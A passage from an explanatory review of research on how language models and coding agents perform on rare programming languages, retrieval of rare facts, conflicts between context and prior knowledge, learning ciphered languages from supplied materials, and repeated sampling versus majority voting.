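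In the basic condition, a model received the problem and documentation for the language, and had to reply with a finished program. Sharma and Chopra then added three solved examples. They report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores they list for each model and language average to a gain of about 0.25 points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.505).

Feedback helped a little more. The researchers ran each program, showed the model the expected and actual outputs along with any error messages, and let it revise the program up to five times. GPT-5.4 solved two Befunge-98 problems with documentation alone, seven with examples, and nine with feedback. Its score on Brainfuck rose from two to five. Having a second model comment on the failures brought no further improvement.

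All the solved problems came from the 20 easiest. No model solved any of the other 60 in any of the five languages, even when Sharma and Chopra sampled eight answers per problem.

The type of failure also varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid code, and the most common fault was a wrong output. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its programs had syntax errors and never ran. In Whitespace, models added visible text even when prompted to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

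Sharma and Chopra link this split to scarcity and count Brainfuck and Befunge-98 among the better-covered languages. But by their own counts, Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, even though it has the best results of the five. Models do far better on the benchmark in Python than in any of the five rare languages, but among those five, repository counts predict performance poorly.

### The same problems with a computer to work on

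In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave these problems to six coding agents for their paper *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in a fixed order and could keep its files from one problem to the next. It had a short reference guide to the language and could run programs on its own inputs any number of times. It could submit up to three programs per problem, each tested on six hidden cases.

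| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

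"Xhigh" is GPT-5.4's highest reasoning setting, which Sharma and Chopra had also used. Scores from two further sessions with each agent and language differed by at most two problems.

The same six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, where they fix reported bugs in popular Python projects. On the rare languages, their averages range from 11.3% to 99.7%. A test on problems that pretraining covers well can therefore hide large differences in how agents perform on rarer problems.

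GPT-5.4 probably did not succeed by recalling memorized solutions, since it solved only two of the Brainfuck problems when it had to answer from the documentation. Sharma and colleagues also counted source files in a public collection of code and found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. This gap is far larger than the ratio of 340 from tagged repositories, perhaps because people who write Brainfuck for fun are more likely to label it.

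### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated code in the rare language, instead of writing that code directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

Opus 4.6 began by writing Brainfuck by hand. Its programs for the first three problems were 102, 5 and 115 bytes long. The fourth problem is to add two integers, and the published tests include 100 + 200 and −50 + −25. Opus's handwritten 1,884-byte program failed. Opus then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program that passed all six tests.

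The basic idea fits in a few lines. This is a simplified illustration, not Opus's code:

```
code, pos = "", 0

def go(cell):
    global code, pos
    code += ">" * (cell - pos) + "<" * (pos - cell)
    pos = cell

def add_into(source, target):
    global code
    go(source)
    code += "[-"
    go(target)
    code += "+"
    go(source)
    code += "]"
```

The function `go` adds the right number of arrows to the Brainfuck program and remembers the current cell. The function `add_into` uses it to build a loop that adds one cell to another. If the first call is `add_into(1, 0)`, the output is `>[-<+>]`, which moves to cell 1 and adds its value to cell 0. If the next call is `add_into(7, 2)`, the output is `>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`. A person or model writing this by hand could easily miscount the arrows, but the generator can't.

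The agents built further layers on functions like these. They named cells so that the Python code could refer to a sign or a carry instead of a position. They stored each number as a row of decimal digits, with one cell per digit and another for the sign. The Brainfuck program then adds 100 and 200 column by column, as people do on paper, so no cell has to hold 300.

Next, the agent ran the generator, ran the resulting program in the interpreter and compared its output with the expected output. When something was wrong, it corrected the Python and regenerated the Brainfuck instead of editing it directly. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus's first generator passed only two of six tests on the addition problem. Opus traced the failures to numbers too large for one cell and to missing support for negative numbers, then rewrote the generator to handle both.

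The work also carried over to later problems. In that same session, Opus reached a problem about least common multiples and used the formula

LCM(a, b) = a / GCD(a, b) × b,

where GCD is the greatest common divisor. It already had code for the GCD and for multiplication from earlier problems, so the main new piece was division. GPT-5.4's generator had much the same structure as Opus's, although the two came from different companies.

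### Separating the tools, the feedback and the familiar language

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. In other runs, they let the agents use a generator but specified its language.

| How the agent produced its Brainfuck | Opus 4.6, solved out of 80 | GPT-5.4 xhigh, solved out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
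| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| Writing it directly | 27 | 29 |

When writing directly, Opus solved 37 fewer problems and GPT-5.4 solved 50 fewer. JavaScript worked almost as well as Python for both agents, and so did Rust for GPT-5.4. The benefit therefore came from having a familiar, general-purpose language in which to organize the work, rather than from Python itself.

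However, the experiment probably overstates the generator's effect. To enforce the ban, the researchers took away the agents' access to the command line, which is useful for much more than running generators. Losing those other uses may explain some of the problems the agents no longer solved.

Together, the two studies give a rough picture of how each kind of help changed GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck.

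| What GPT-5.4 xhigh could use | Solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 2 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| An agent's workspace, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| An agent's workspace and a Python generator | 79 |

The increase from 5 to 29 reflects several changes at once, including saved files, three submissions and a different reference guide. The first two rows also come from a different study, so the differences between rows don't exactly measure what each tool contributed. Still, the largest increase on Brainfuck came with the generator.

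The results for Shakespeare were different. GPT-5.4 solved two of its 80 problems from documentation alone and all 80 as an agent. Agents mostly wrote their programs directly, and Sharma and colleagues report that banning generators barely affected the results. A workspace and the ability to test programs apparently made up for very thin coverage of the language. However, the two studies documented Shakespeare differently. A sample program in *EsoLang-Bench* contains the line "You are 72", which the agents' reference guide lists as invalid.

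The case of Whitespace is less clear. In the main text, Sharma and colleagues describe its programs as often short enough to write directly, but in an appendix they report that Opus wrote an 84-line generator before attempting the first problem and used it from then on.

### Advice, working code and more test runs

Weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build one that worked. To find out which, the researchers gave three of them written advice based on Opus's successful session. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test many kinds of input, and fix the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of working Python code, which contained no solutions to the problems.

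| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made little difference. Opus scored 64 unaided on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched that score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use reliable tools once they had them, so their difficulty was evidently in building them. Haiku 4.5 could neither build such tools nor use them.

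The Brainfuck library contained functions for allocating cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, along with notes that Opus had written. The only code in the Befunge-98 library was a simulator for Befunge-98 programs. The agents could already run programs in the official interpreter, so GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 15 to 64 is surprising. The simulator may have helped because it laid out the language's rules in Python, which the model could read far more easily than a Befunge-98 grid.

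Sharma and colleagues also limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 interpreter runs per problem. Opus did better with more runs in both languages. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku solved about four problems in each language at every limit. Feedback from the interpreter shows that a program is wrong, but the agent still has to work out why and fix it.

Stronger agents didn't succeed simply by generating more text either. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens Sonnet used. It built reusable code early, so later problems took fewer tokens.

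### Are these languages just hard?

Low scores on *EsoLang-Bench* could reflect the difficulty of its languages more than a lack of training data. Their inventors made them difficult on purpose, as jokes or challenges, and even an expert would take far longer to write a program in Brainfuck than in Python.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't usually reduce strong models to single-digit scores. AI systems have solved olympiad problems and produced new mathematical results, and models do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. When other researchers made a task about recognizing convex functions steadily more complex, accuracy fell gradually, whereas on the rare-language problems it drops suddenly to zero after the easiest ones. Sharma and Chopra conclude that scarce training data is probably the main cause, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

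The reply is only partly convincing, because the objection is about the difficulty of the languages. The perfect scores in Python already show that the problems are easy, and success in olympiad mathematics is weak evidence of how hard it is to keep track of a thousand arrows. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Chopra themselves describe the languages' deliberately exotic syntax as a more important source of difficulty than their rarity.

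The later experiments with agents also support the objection, at least for Brainfuck. GPT-5.4's score rose from 29 to 79 with a generator, which handles the bookkeeping but doesn't make Brainfuck any more common in the training data. Shakespeare is much rarer than Brainfuck by either count, yet GPT-5.4 solved all the Shakespeare problems while mostly writing the code directly.

Unfamiliarity seems to matter more when a model gets only one attempt. Most of GPT-5.4's single attempts in Shakespeare broke documented rules, such as the requirement to introduce characters before they speak. The same model could correct such mistakes when it had an interpreter to test against. The results therefore suggest that unfamiliar grammar and laborious bookkeeping are separate obstacles, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the benchmark's low scores.

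To separate the effect of a language's rarity from that of its complexity, Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing small languages of equal complexity and varying how often each appears in a model's training data. Huang and colleagues, and Renduchintala and Bhatia, have already run similar experiments with artificial tasks and grammatical patterns, so the method is practical for small models.

### Less exotic languages

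Solved examples have helped more in some other esoteric languages. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) describes tests on four languages, including Pyth and Minipy. The researchers had a DeepSeek model solve some problems, checked its solutions by hand and inserted the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on one set of problems in Pyth and from 51% to 65% on a different set in Minipy.

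Sharma and Chopra explain the contrast with their own results by saying that the four languages derive from Python and have very similar syntax, so an example can connect the new language to one the model knows well. This is plausible for Minipy but less so for Pyth, which LMU's teaching page *Esoteric Languages* lists among languages designed for extremely short and dense programs. The choice of examples may also matter, because the Pyth and Minipy prompts included problems similar to the one being solved, while Sharma and Chopra used the same three easy programs for every problem in a language.

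Languages that people use for real work are a better guide to everyday performance. MultiPL-E, a 2023 benchmark, extended testing to 18 programming languages, and related studies often found that models did worse in the less common ones. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) uses four models and three benchmarks to compare Python and Java with five low-resource languages (R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket) and two with almost no public code, Gleam and MoonBit.

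Models generally scored lower in the low-resource languages than in Python and Java, but in several cases the scores were comparable. The open models solved more than half the problems on the first attempt in 20 of 30 combinations of model, language and benchmark. The researchers conclude that low-resource languages may no longer be as challenging as earlier studies reported. They also note that models may do better in a language that is similar to a common one, which would be another case of good coverage in one area making up for thin coverage in another.

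Among popular languages, the link between frequency and performance can disappear. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*, translated 267 tasks from Python into five other languages to create the MultiOOP benchmark. They tested 14 models and found no positive relationship between how widely people use a language and how well the models write it. The results for GPT-4o mini, one of the best of the 14, are typical.

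| Language | Popularity group | Passed the tests | Also used the requested classes and functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | high | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| Java | high | 17.0% | 0.8% |
| JavaScript | medium | 52.4% | 30.4% |
| C++ | medium | 23.1% | 15.3% |
| PHP | low | 57.6% | 4.4% |
| C# | low | 21.7% | 12.6% |

PHP is in the low group but nearly equals Python on the tests, while Java is in the high group and comes last. Wang and colleagues suggest that the quality and diversity of training data may matter more than a language's popularity. A simpler explanation that also fits the table is that tasks and tests translated from Python may better suit languages that, like Python, don't require programmers to declare the type of each variable. GPT-4o mini scored above 50% in the three languages of this kind and below 25% in the three that require declarations.

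MultiOOP also covers too narrow a range of popularity to show much about rarity. Its six languages differ by a factor of only about five in their share of GitHub activity, whereas Python has 340 times as many tagged repositories as Brainfuck. The models are also old, and most of them still did best in Python. The study is good evidence against expecting models' scores to follow usage rankings among popular languages, but it doesn't show how models perform in a company's private language with no public code.

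## When documents and examples in the prompt help or hurt

Text added to the prompt can supply knowledge that training left out, such as the manual for a company's private programming language, but it can also lead a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given. Searching for documents helps most with rare facts and can lower accuracy on famous ones. Word lists and manuals help models with unfamiliar languages and code libraries, though usually less than good coverage in training would.

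### A formula for the gain from retrieval

In retrieval, a search program called a retriever looks through a collection such as Wikipedia and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The average gain in accuracy is

gain = r·a + (1 − r)·b − p.

Here p is the model's accuracy without documents, and r is the chance that the retriever finds the right passage. The model's accuracy is a when it receives the right passage and b when it receives a wrong one. The figures below are invented.

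| | p | r | a | b | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular fact | 90% | 70% | 95% | 50% | 81.5% | −8.5 points |
| Rare fact | 15% | 60% | 90% | 5% | 56% | +41 points |

The retriever finds the right passage more often for the popular fact, yet retrieval lowers accuracy there because the model has more to lose. A right passage adds only 5 points to its accuracy, while a wrong one costs 40. Retrieval breaks even when

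r = (p − b) / (a − b),

which is 89% for the popular fact and 12% for the rare one.

Whether added text helps or hurts therefore depends on its quality (r), the strength of the model's prior (p and b), and whether the model can apply what it reads (a). A strong prior raises p, which leaves less to gain, but it can also raise b by helping the model ignore a wrong passage.

### Retrieving only for rare facts

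When Kandpal and colleagues always gave models the right paragraph, the models did best on the rarest facts, the reverse of the usual trend. They also tested a real retriever, BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives uncommon words more weight. It found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts, but adding its top three paragraphs still raised accuracy at every level of frequency, most of all on rare facts.

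The losses on popular facts became visible with a stronger model. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities that range from famous to obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. A version of GPT-3 answered about a third correctly. Adding one passage from a retriever called Contriever raised its accuracy by 7 points overall, but it made many answers wrong as well as correcting many others.

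| Without retrieval | With retrieval | Share of questions | How often the passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 24% | 83% |
| right | wrong | 10% | 14% |
| wrong | right | 17% | 88% |
| wrong | wrong | 49% | 11% |

These figures imply that r, a and b were about 42%, 84% and 10% respectively. With p at 34%, the formula gives the observed gain of 7 points. The figures also show that a bad passage can do harm. When the passage didn't contain the answer, GPT-3 correctly answered only about a third of the questions it could answer unaided.

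Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, which adds passages only when the subject's page views are below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, such as who directed a film or where a person was born. The best version, which also used background passages written by GPT-3, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Skipping unnecessary searches also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from the rule because they needed retrieval for almost every question.

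An entity's popularity is only a rough guide to how well a model recalls facts about it. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts* (2024) reports that models often recall common kinds of facts about uncommon entities. Its version of the rule therefore uses the frequency of both the entity and the relation in the question.

### Tests on newer models

Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, asked models which Wikipedia article a marked name or phrase in a text refers to. Each text was in one of five Asian languages and came with an image. In one example, a Japanese text mentions only a "cruise ship", but the photograph shows the name Diamond Princess on the hull.

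The table shows how retrieval changed the accuracy of two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, one trained to use thinking and one not. Rare entities here are the 5% with articles in the fewest language editions of Wikipedia.

| Model and retriever | All entities | Rare entities |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, BM25 | −4.9 points | +12.6 points |
| With thinking, BM25 | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| With thinking, search by embeddings | +3.8 | +18.8 |

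The model without thinking showed the same split as the invented cases. It searched three or four times per question and often repeated earlier queries, which filled its context with irrelevant results. The model with thinking searched less and refined its queries more often. Thinking without retrieval made no significant difference on rare entities, which is consistent with the idea that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have already stored.

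Using search results well also takes some ability. The 2-billion-parameter versions did worse overall with either retriever, whether or not they used thinking. The researchers forced every model to search at least once, so a model that could choose not to search might lose less on common entities.

Pengpun and colleagues also measured rarity in 15 ways, including page views, article length and the number of statements in the database Wikidata. On average, only 37% of the rarest 5% of entities by one measure were also among the rarest 5% by another. An earlier specialist model lost about 37 points of accuracy both on entities with few page views and on those with few Wikidata statements. A rule based only on page views would therefore skip retrieval for many entities that need it.

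Retrieval can narrow the performance gap between questions about famous and obscure subjects. *ADAM* (2025), a benchmark of questions about people's lives, reports that without documents, GPT-4 scored about 65% on the least popular people and over 90% on the most popular. Retrieval raised most scores for closed models above 95%, but some of the gap remained.

### Why retrievers do worse on rare entities

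Many retrievers are also models trained on text, so they too have a long tail of subjects they rarely saw in training. They turn the question and each passage into embeddings and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the top ten passages retrieved for PopQA questions contained the answer.

| Retriever | Rare entities | Frequent entities |
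|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (embeddings, larger model) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever after training on rare entities | 74.5% | 81.3% |

The embedding retrievers did far worse on rare entities than on frequent ones, while BM25 did better. A likely reason is that matching a rare name narrows the search to a few passages, whereas a famous name appears in thousands. An embedding can also blur the difference between similar names, such as John X and John XIX.

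The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who generated questions about rare entities from Wikidata. They kept the questions that a second model could reconstruct from their embeddings, expecting these to be easier to learn. Fine-tuning Contriever on 22,000 such questions added 22 points on rare entities. Random selection from the same pool gave 66.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain came simply from training on rare entities. The improved retriever still had trouble with unusual spellings, and the researchers got better results by sending some questions to BM25 instead.

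Some entities are hard for retrievers to find because of where their embeddings lie. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) searched for entities using related subjects, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. Contriever ranked the target in the top 50 of 800 candidates about 11% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. These searches never named the target, so a user who types its name should do much better. But for each retriever they studied, they could partly predict from an entity's embedding how often searches would miss it. Adding short Wikipedia descriptions to documents that mention such entities improved results for all eight retrievers.

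Pengpun and colleagues' best system still made errors mostly because its searches missed the relevant passages. In 72% of its errors, no search had returned the right entity. In another 23.5%, the model considered the right entity but rejected it.

### When the context contradicts the prior

The value of b depends partly on whether a model follows a wrong passage or keeps its own answer. The same tendency matters when the passage is right and the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how far a context c changes the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer y:

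persuasion(c) = Σ p(y | c) log₂ [p(y | c) / p(y)].

Here p(y | c) is the probability of answer y given context c, and p(y) is the answer's average probability across all the contexts tested. An entity's susceptibility is the average persuasion score of those contexts for a question about that entity.

As an invented example, suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, and half the contexts assert each one.

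| Subject of the question | P(X) when the context asserts X | P(X) when the context asserts Y | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure country | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Familiar country | 95% | 90% | 0.007 bits |

The model's answer about the obscure country depends almost entirely on the context, while its answer about the familiar one is X regardless of the context. Low susceptibility means that the context had little effect on the answer, which may still be wrong.

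Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of question about real and invented entities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context in the prompt than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training corpus, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Susceptibility was rarely high for very frequent entities but varied widely for rare ones.

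Newer models follow context readily, even for famous facts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence about the subject of each of 450 PopQA questions. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model answered first, and then a new message said that a source disagreed. A separate test of 100 questions included an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" are the least and most viewed thirds of the subjects.

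| Model | Sentence first: obscure | Sentence first: famous | After answering: obscure | After answering: famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
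| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Familiarity made little difference to four of the models when the false sentence came first. Except with Gemini, familiarity mattered more once a model had given its own answer. Instructions had the largest effect on the three closed models. All five models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document.

Without any added sentence, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the added sentence could not have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Because every added sentence was false, an instruction to distrust documents would have protected the models here, but it could also stop them from accepting a correction.

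A plausible false passage in the prompt can greatly reduce accuracy even when the task doesn't call for a document. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between a passage and the model's knowledge lowered performance on every type of task that required knowledge. Less plausible passages did less harm when models were supposed to rely on their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks in that study fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the false passage was highly plausible.

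Popularity may not be the best predictor of which facts are hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts that change over time or are open to dispute were harder to override with context. Facts that change are also the ones that most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on PopQA when using the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata entry as a proxy for these properties. But PopQA consists mainly of stable facts, such as who directed a film, and many edits to an entry have nothing to do with the fact in question.

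### Learning a language from supplied materials

A model can often copy a fact from a passage, but using a skill requires it to apply what it reads. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant symptoms. The models still had to know which disease causes those symptoms.

Language learning is a more direct test, because the prompt can include the missing rules and vocabulary. In 2023, researchers first tried this with Kalamang, a language that models had hardly seen. They gave the models a word list, translated sentences and a grammar book. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found most of the grammar book's benefit came from its example sentences and word translations.

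Few people can judge translations into a language like Kalamang, so Bafna and colleagues created unfamiliar languages by consistently replacing each letter in ten well-documented ones, including French, Turkish and Hindi, with another. They presented the results to the models as new languages. The cipher preserves the grammar, and the researchers can reverse it to score the output with ordinary tools. They checked that the models couldn't undo the cipher themselves, even with step-by-step instructions.

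The researchers first gave GPT-5.1 dictionary entries for the words in the text, then added three translated examples chosen for their similarity to it. Next, they added entries for the words' basic forms, grammatical labels such as tense and case, and a short description of the language's word order.

Translation into English generally improved with more materials. Translation from English was barely better than the output of a program that replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent. Even with all the materials, an automatic grader gave the worst possible score to 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those from English. The researchers read samples in four of the languages and judged the output unusable in both directions.

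The errors show why a word list isn't enough. GPT-5.1 translated "firm famous for sausage" into the ciphered French for "farm celebrity for sausage", because the list gave the wrong sense of "firm". It translated "in other words" literally, as "inside other words". It also ignored some of the correct translations in the list.

A more complete word list made the clearest difference. When the researchers used Google Translate to supply a meaning for almost every word, including inflected forms, translation into English improved for German by more than 10 points on xCOMET, a measure of meaning. Translation from English remained poor because the model still couldn't put the words together correctly.

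A related language that the model knows well can help with word order. To translate English into ciphered Marathi, for example, the researchers first translated the English into Hindi and gave the model word meanings and examples in Hindi. Human judges found the word order more natural in all three languages they compared, although the overall quality improved only slightly.

Familiar languages also helped with multiple-choice questions in the ciphered languages. GPT-5.1 did better when it used the materials to translate a question into English and answered that version than when it used them to answer directly. Coding agents benefited similarly from writing Python programs to produce Brainfuck.

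The results may understate what current models can do with a real rare language. Such a language often shares words with better-known relatives, and the cipher hides these similarities. Bafna and colleagues also did not test other methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

### Documentation for unfamiliar code libraries

Documentation has helped more with code libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A program that uses an obscure Python library is still mostly ordinary Python, so the model only has to learn the functions' names, inputs and behavior. Three solved examples barely helped models write programs in Brainfuck and other esoteric languages.

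*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested models on four less common Python libraries with 1,017 functions and other components. Retrieving the libraries' documentation raised the models' rate of correct use by 83–220%, to roughly two to three times its original level.

Documentation also helps when a library has changed since the model was trained. In this case, the model knows the library, but only the old version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) found that structured documentation improved results more than a larger model, a different model family or prompts that encouraged reasoning. Asking models to review their own work helped most when a familiar function had changed slightly or a new function was unfamiliar. Models still made mistakes after adopting the update. For example, one gave a numerical integration function a nonexistent option, "genz-malek".

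Private libraries are a stricter test because models have probably never seen them. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) gave models the specifications and source code of exactly the functions they needed, so retrieval errors couldn't explain any failures. On 12 of 16 measures, these models scored below models that had trained on the library and received no documentation in the prompt. Retrieved examples of the functions in use improved the untrained models' results on all 16 measures, but never to the level of the trained models. Even with perfect retrieval, models can perform well below those trained on the library.

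## Why repeated attempts need some initial chance of success

When documents in the prompt aren't enough, a model can try many times. A hundred attempts raise a 1% chance of success to better than even, but a one-in-a-million chance stays close to zero. The user also needs a checker that can recognize a right answer among the wrong ones. Without one, users usually take the most common answer, which favors whatever the model's prior makes most likely.

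### How the chances add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the pass@k formula.

| Attempts | p = 0.01 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If p, the chance of success per attempt, is 10,000 times smaller, a model needs about 10,000 times as many attempts to have the same 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For such problems, something has to raise p first, such as better context, feedback or further training.

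Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so unlimited attempts would in principle produce every answer. But *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with only n samples, a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. The researchers drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from each model.

Sharma and Chopra found that models solved none of the 60 harder problems in Brainfuck and other esoteric languages, but they drew only eight samples per problem. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Across all 60 problems, however, the 480 failures suggest that the average chance of success was below about 0.6%.

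A benchmark's pass@k is an average over problems, so how much it rises with more attempts depends heavily on the hardest ones. In an example from *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), one model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. With 100 attempts, the first reaches only 70%, because it still usually fails its hardest problem, while the second reaches 99.8%.

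Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave older models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1%. All eight Pythia models stayed at zero. The researchers suspect this is because Pythia had trained on less code. On MATH, a set of word problems, even a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since a MATH solution needed only the right final answer, whereas a CodeContests program had to pass every test.

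Repeated attempts can also fail to produce a fact that the model has stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal activations, as Ye and colleagues did, and used it to score the answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the right answer.

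Using a probe to score and choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer. The researchers estimate that a further 40% was out of reach for any scorer because the right answers never appeared in the samples.

### Voting without a checker

Tests can check a program, and Lean can check a formal proof. With a perfect checker, pass@N is the success rate a user gets. For many other questions, people use majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples several answers and returns the most common one.

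In the invented rot-13 example, the weaker model correctly decoded "pbqr" as "code" 18% of the time and decoded it as "come" the other 82%. A program can easily check each candidate by encoding it again and comparing the result with the message.

| Attempts | "Code" wins the vote | "Code" appears and passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 99.3% |

Given the same 25 answers, the checker will almost certainly select a correct one, but the vote will almost certainly select a wrong one. As the number of votes grows, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, so accuracy on a problem approaches 100% if that answer is correct and zero if it is wrong.

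As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out, the right answer can win the vote with only 20% of the samples if the wrong answers all differ. It loses when a single wrong answer is more common, which is likely when the problem resembles a familiar one with a different solution.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared voting over 64 samples with giving a single answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on some questions outweighed the losses.

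The high share of questions with losses is less serious because both models were usually wrong to begin with. If the right answer has a 10% chance, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. The more practical problem is that strong agreement was a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%.

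These are small models without thinking. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

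where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If three of four wrong answers are the same, C is 6/12, or 0.5.

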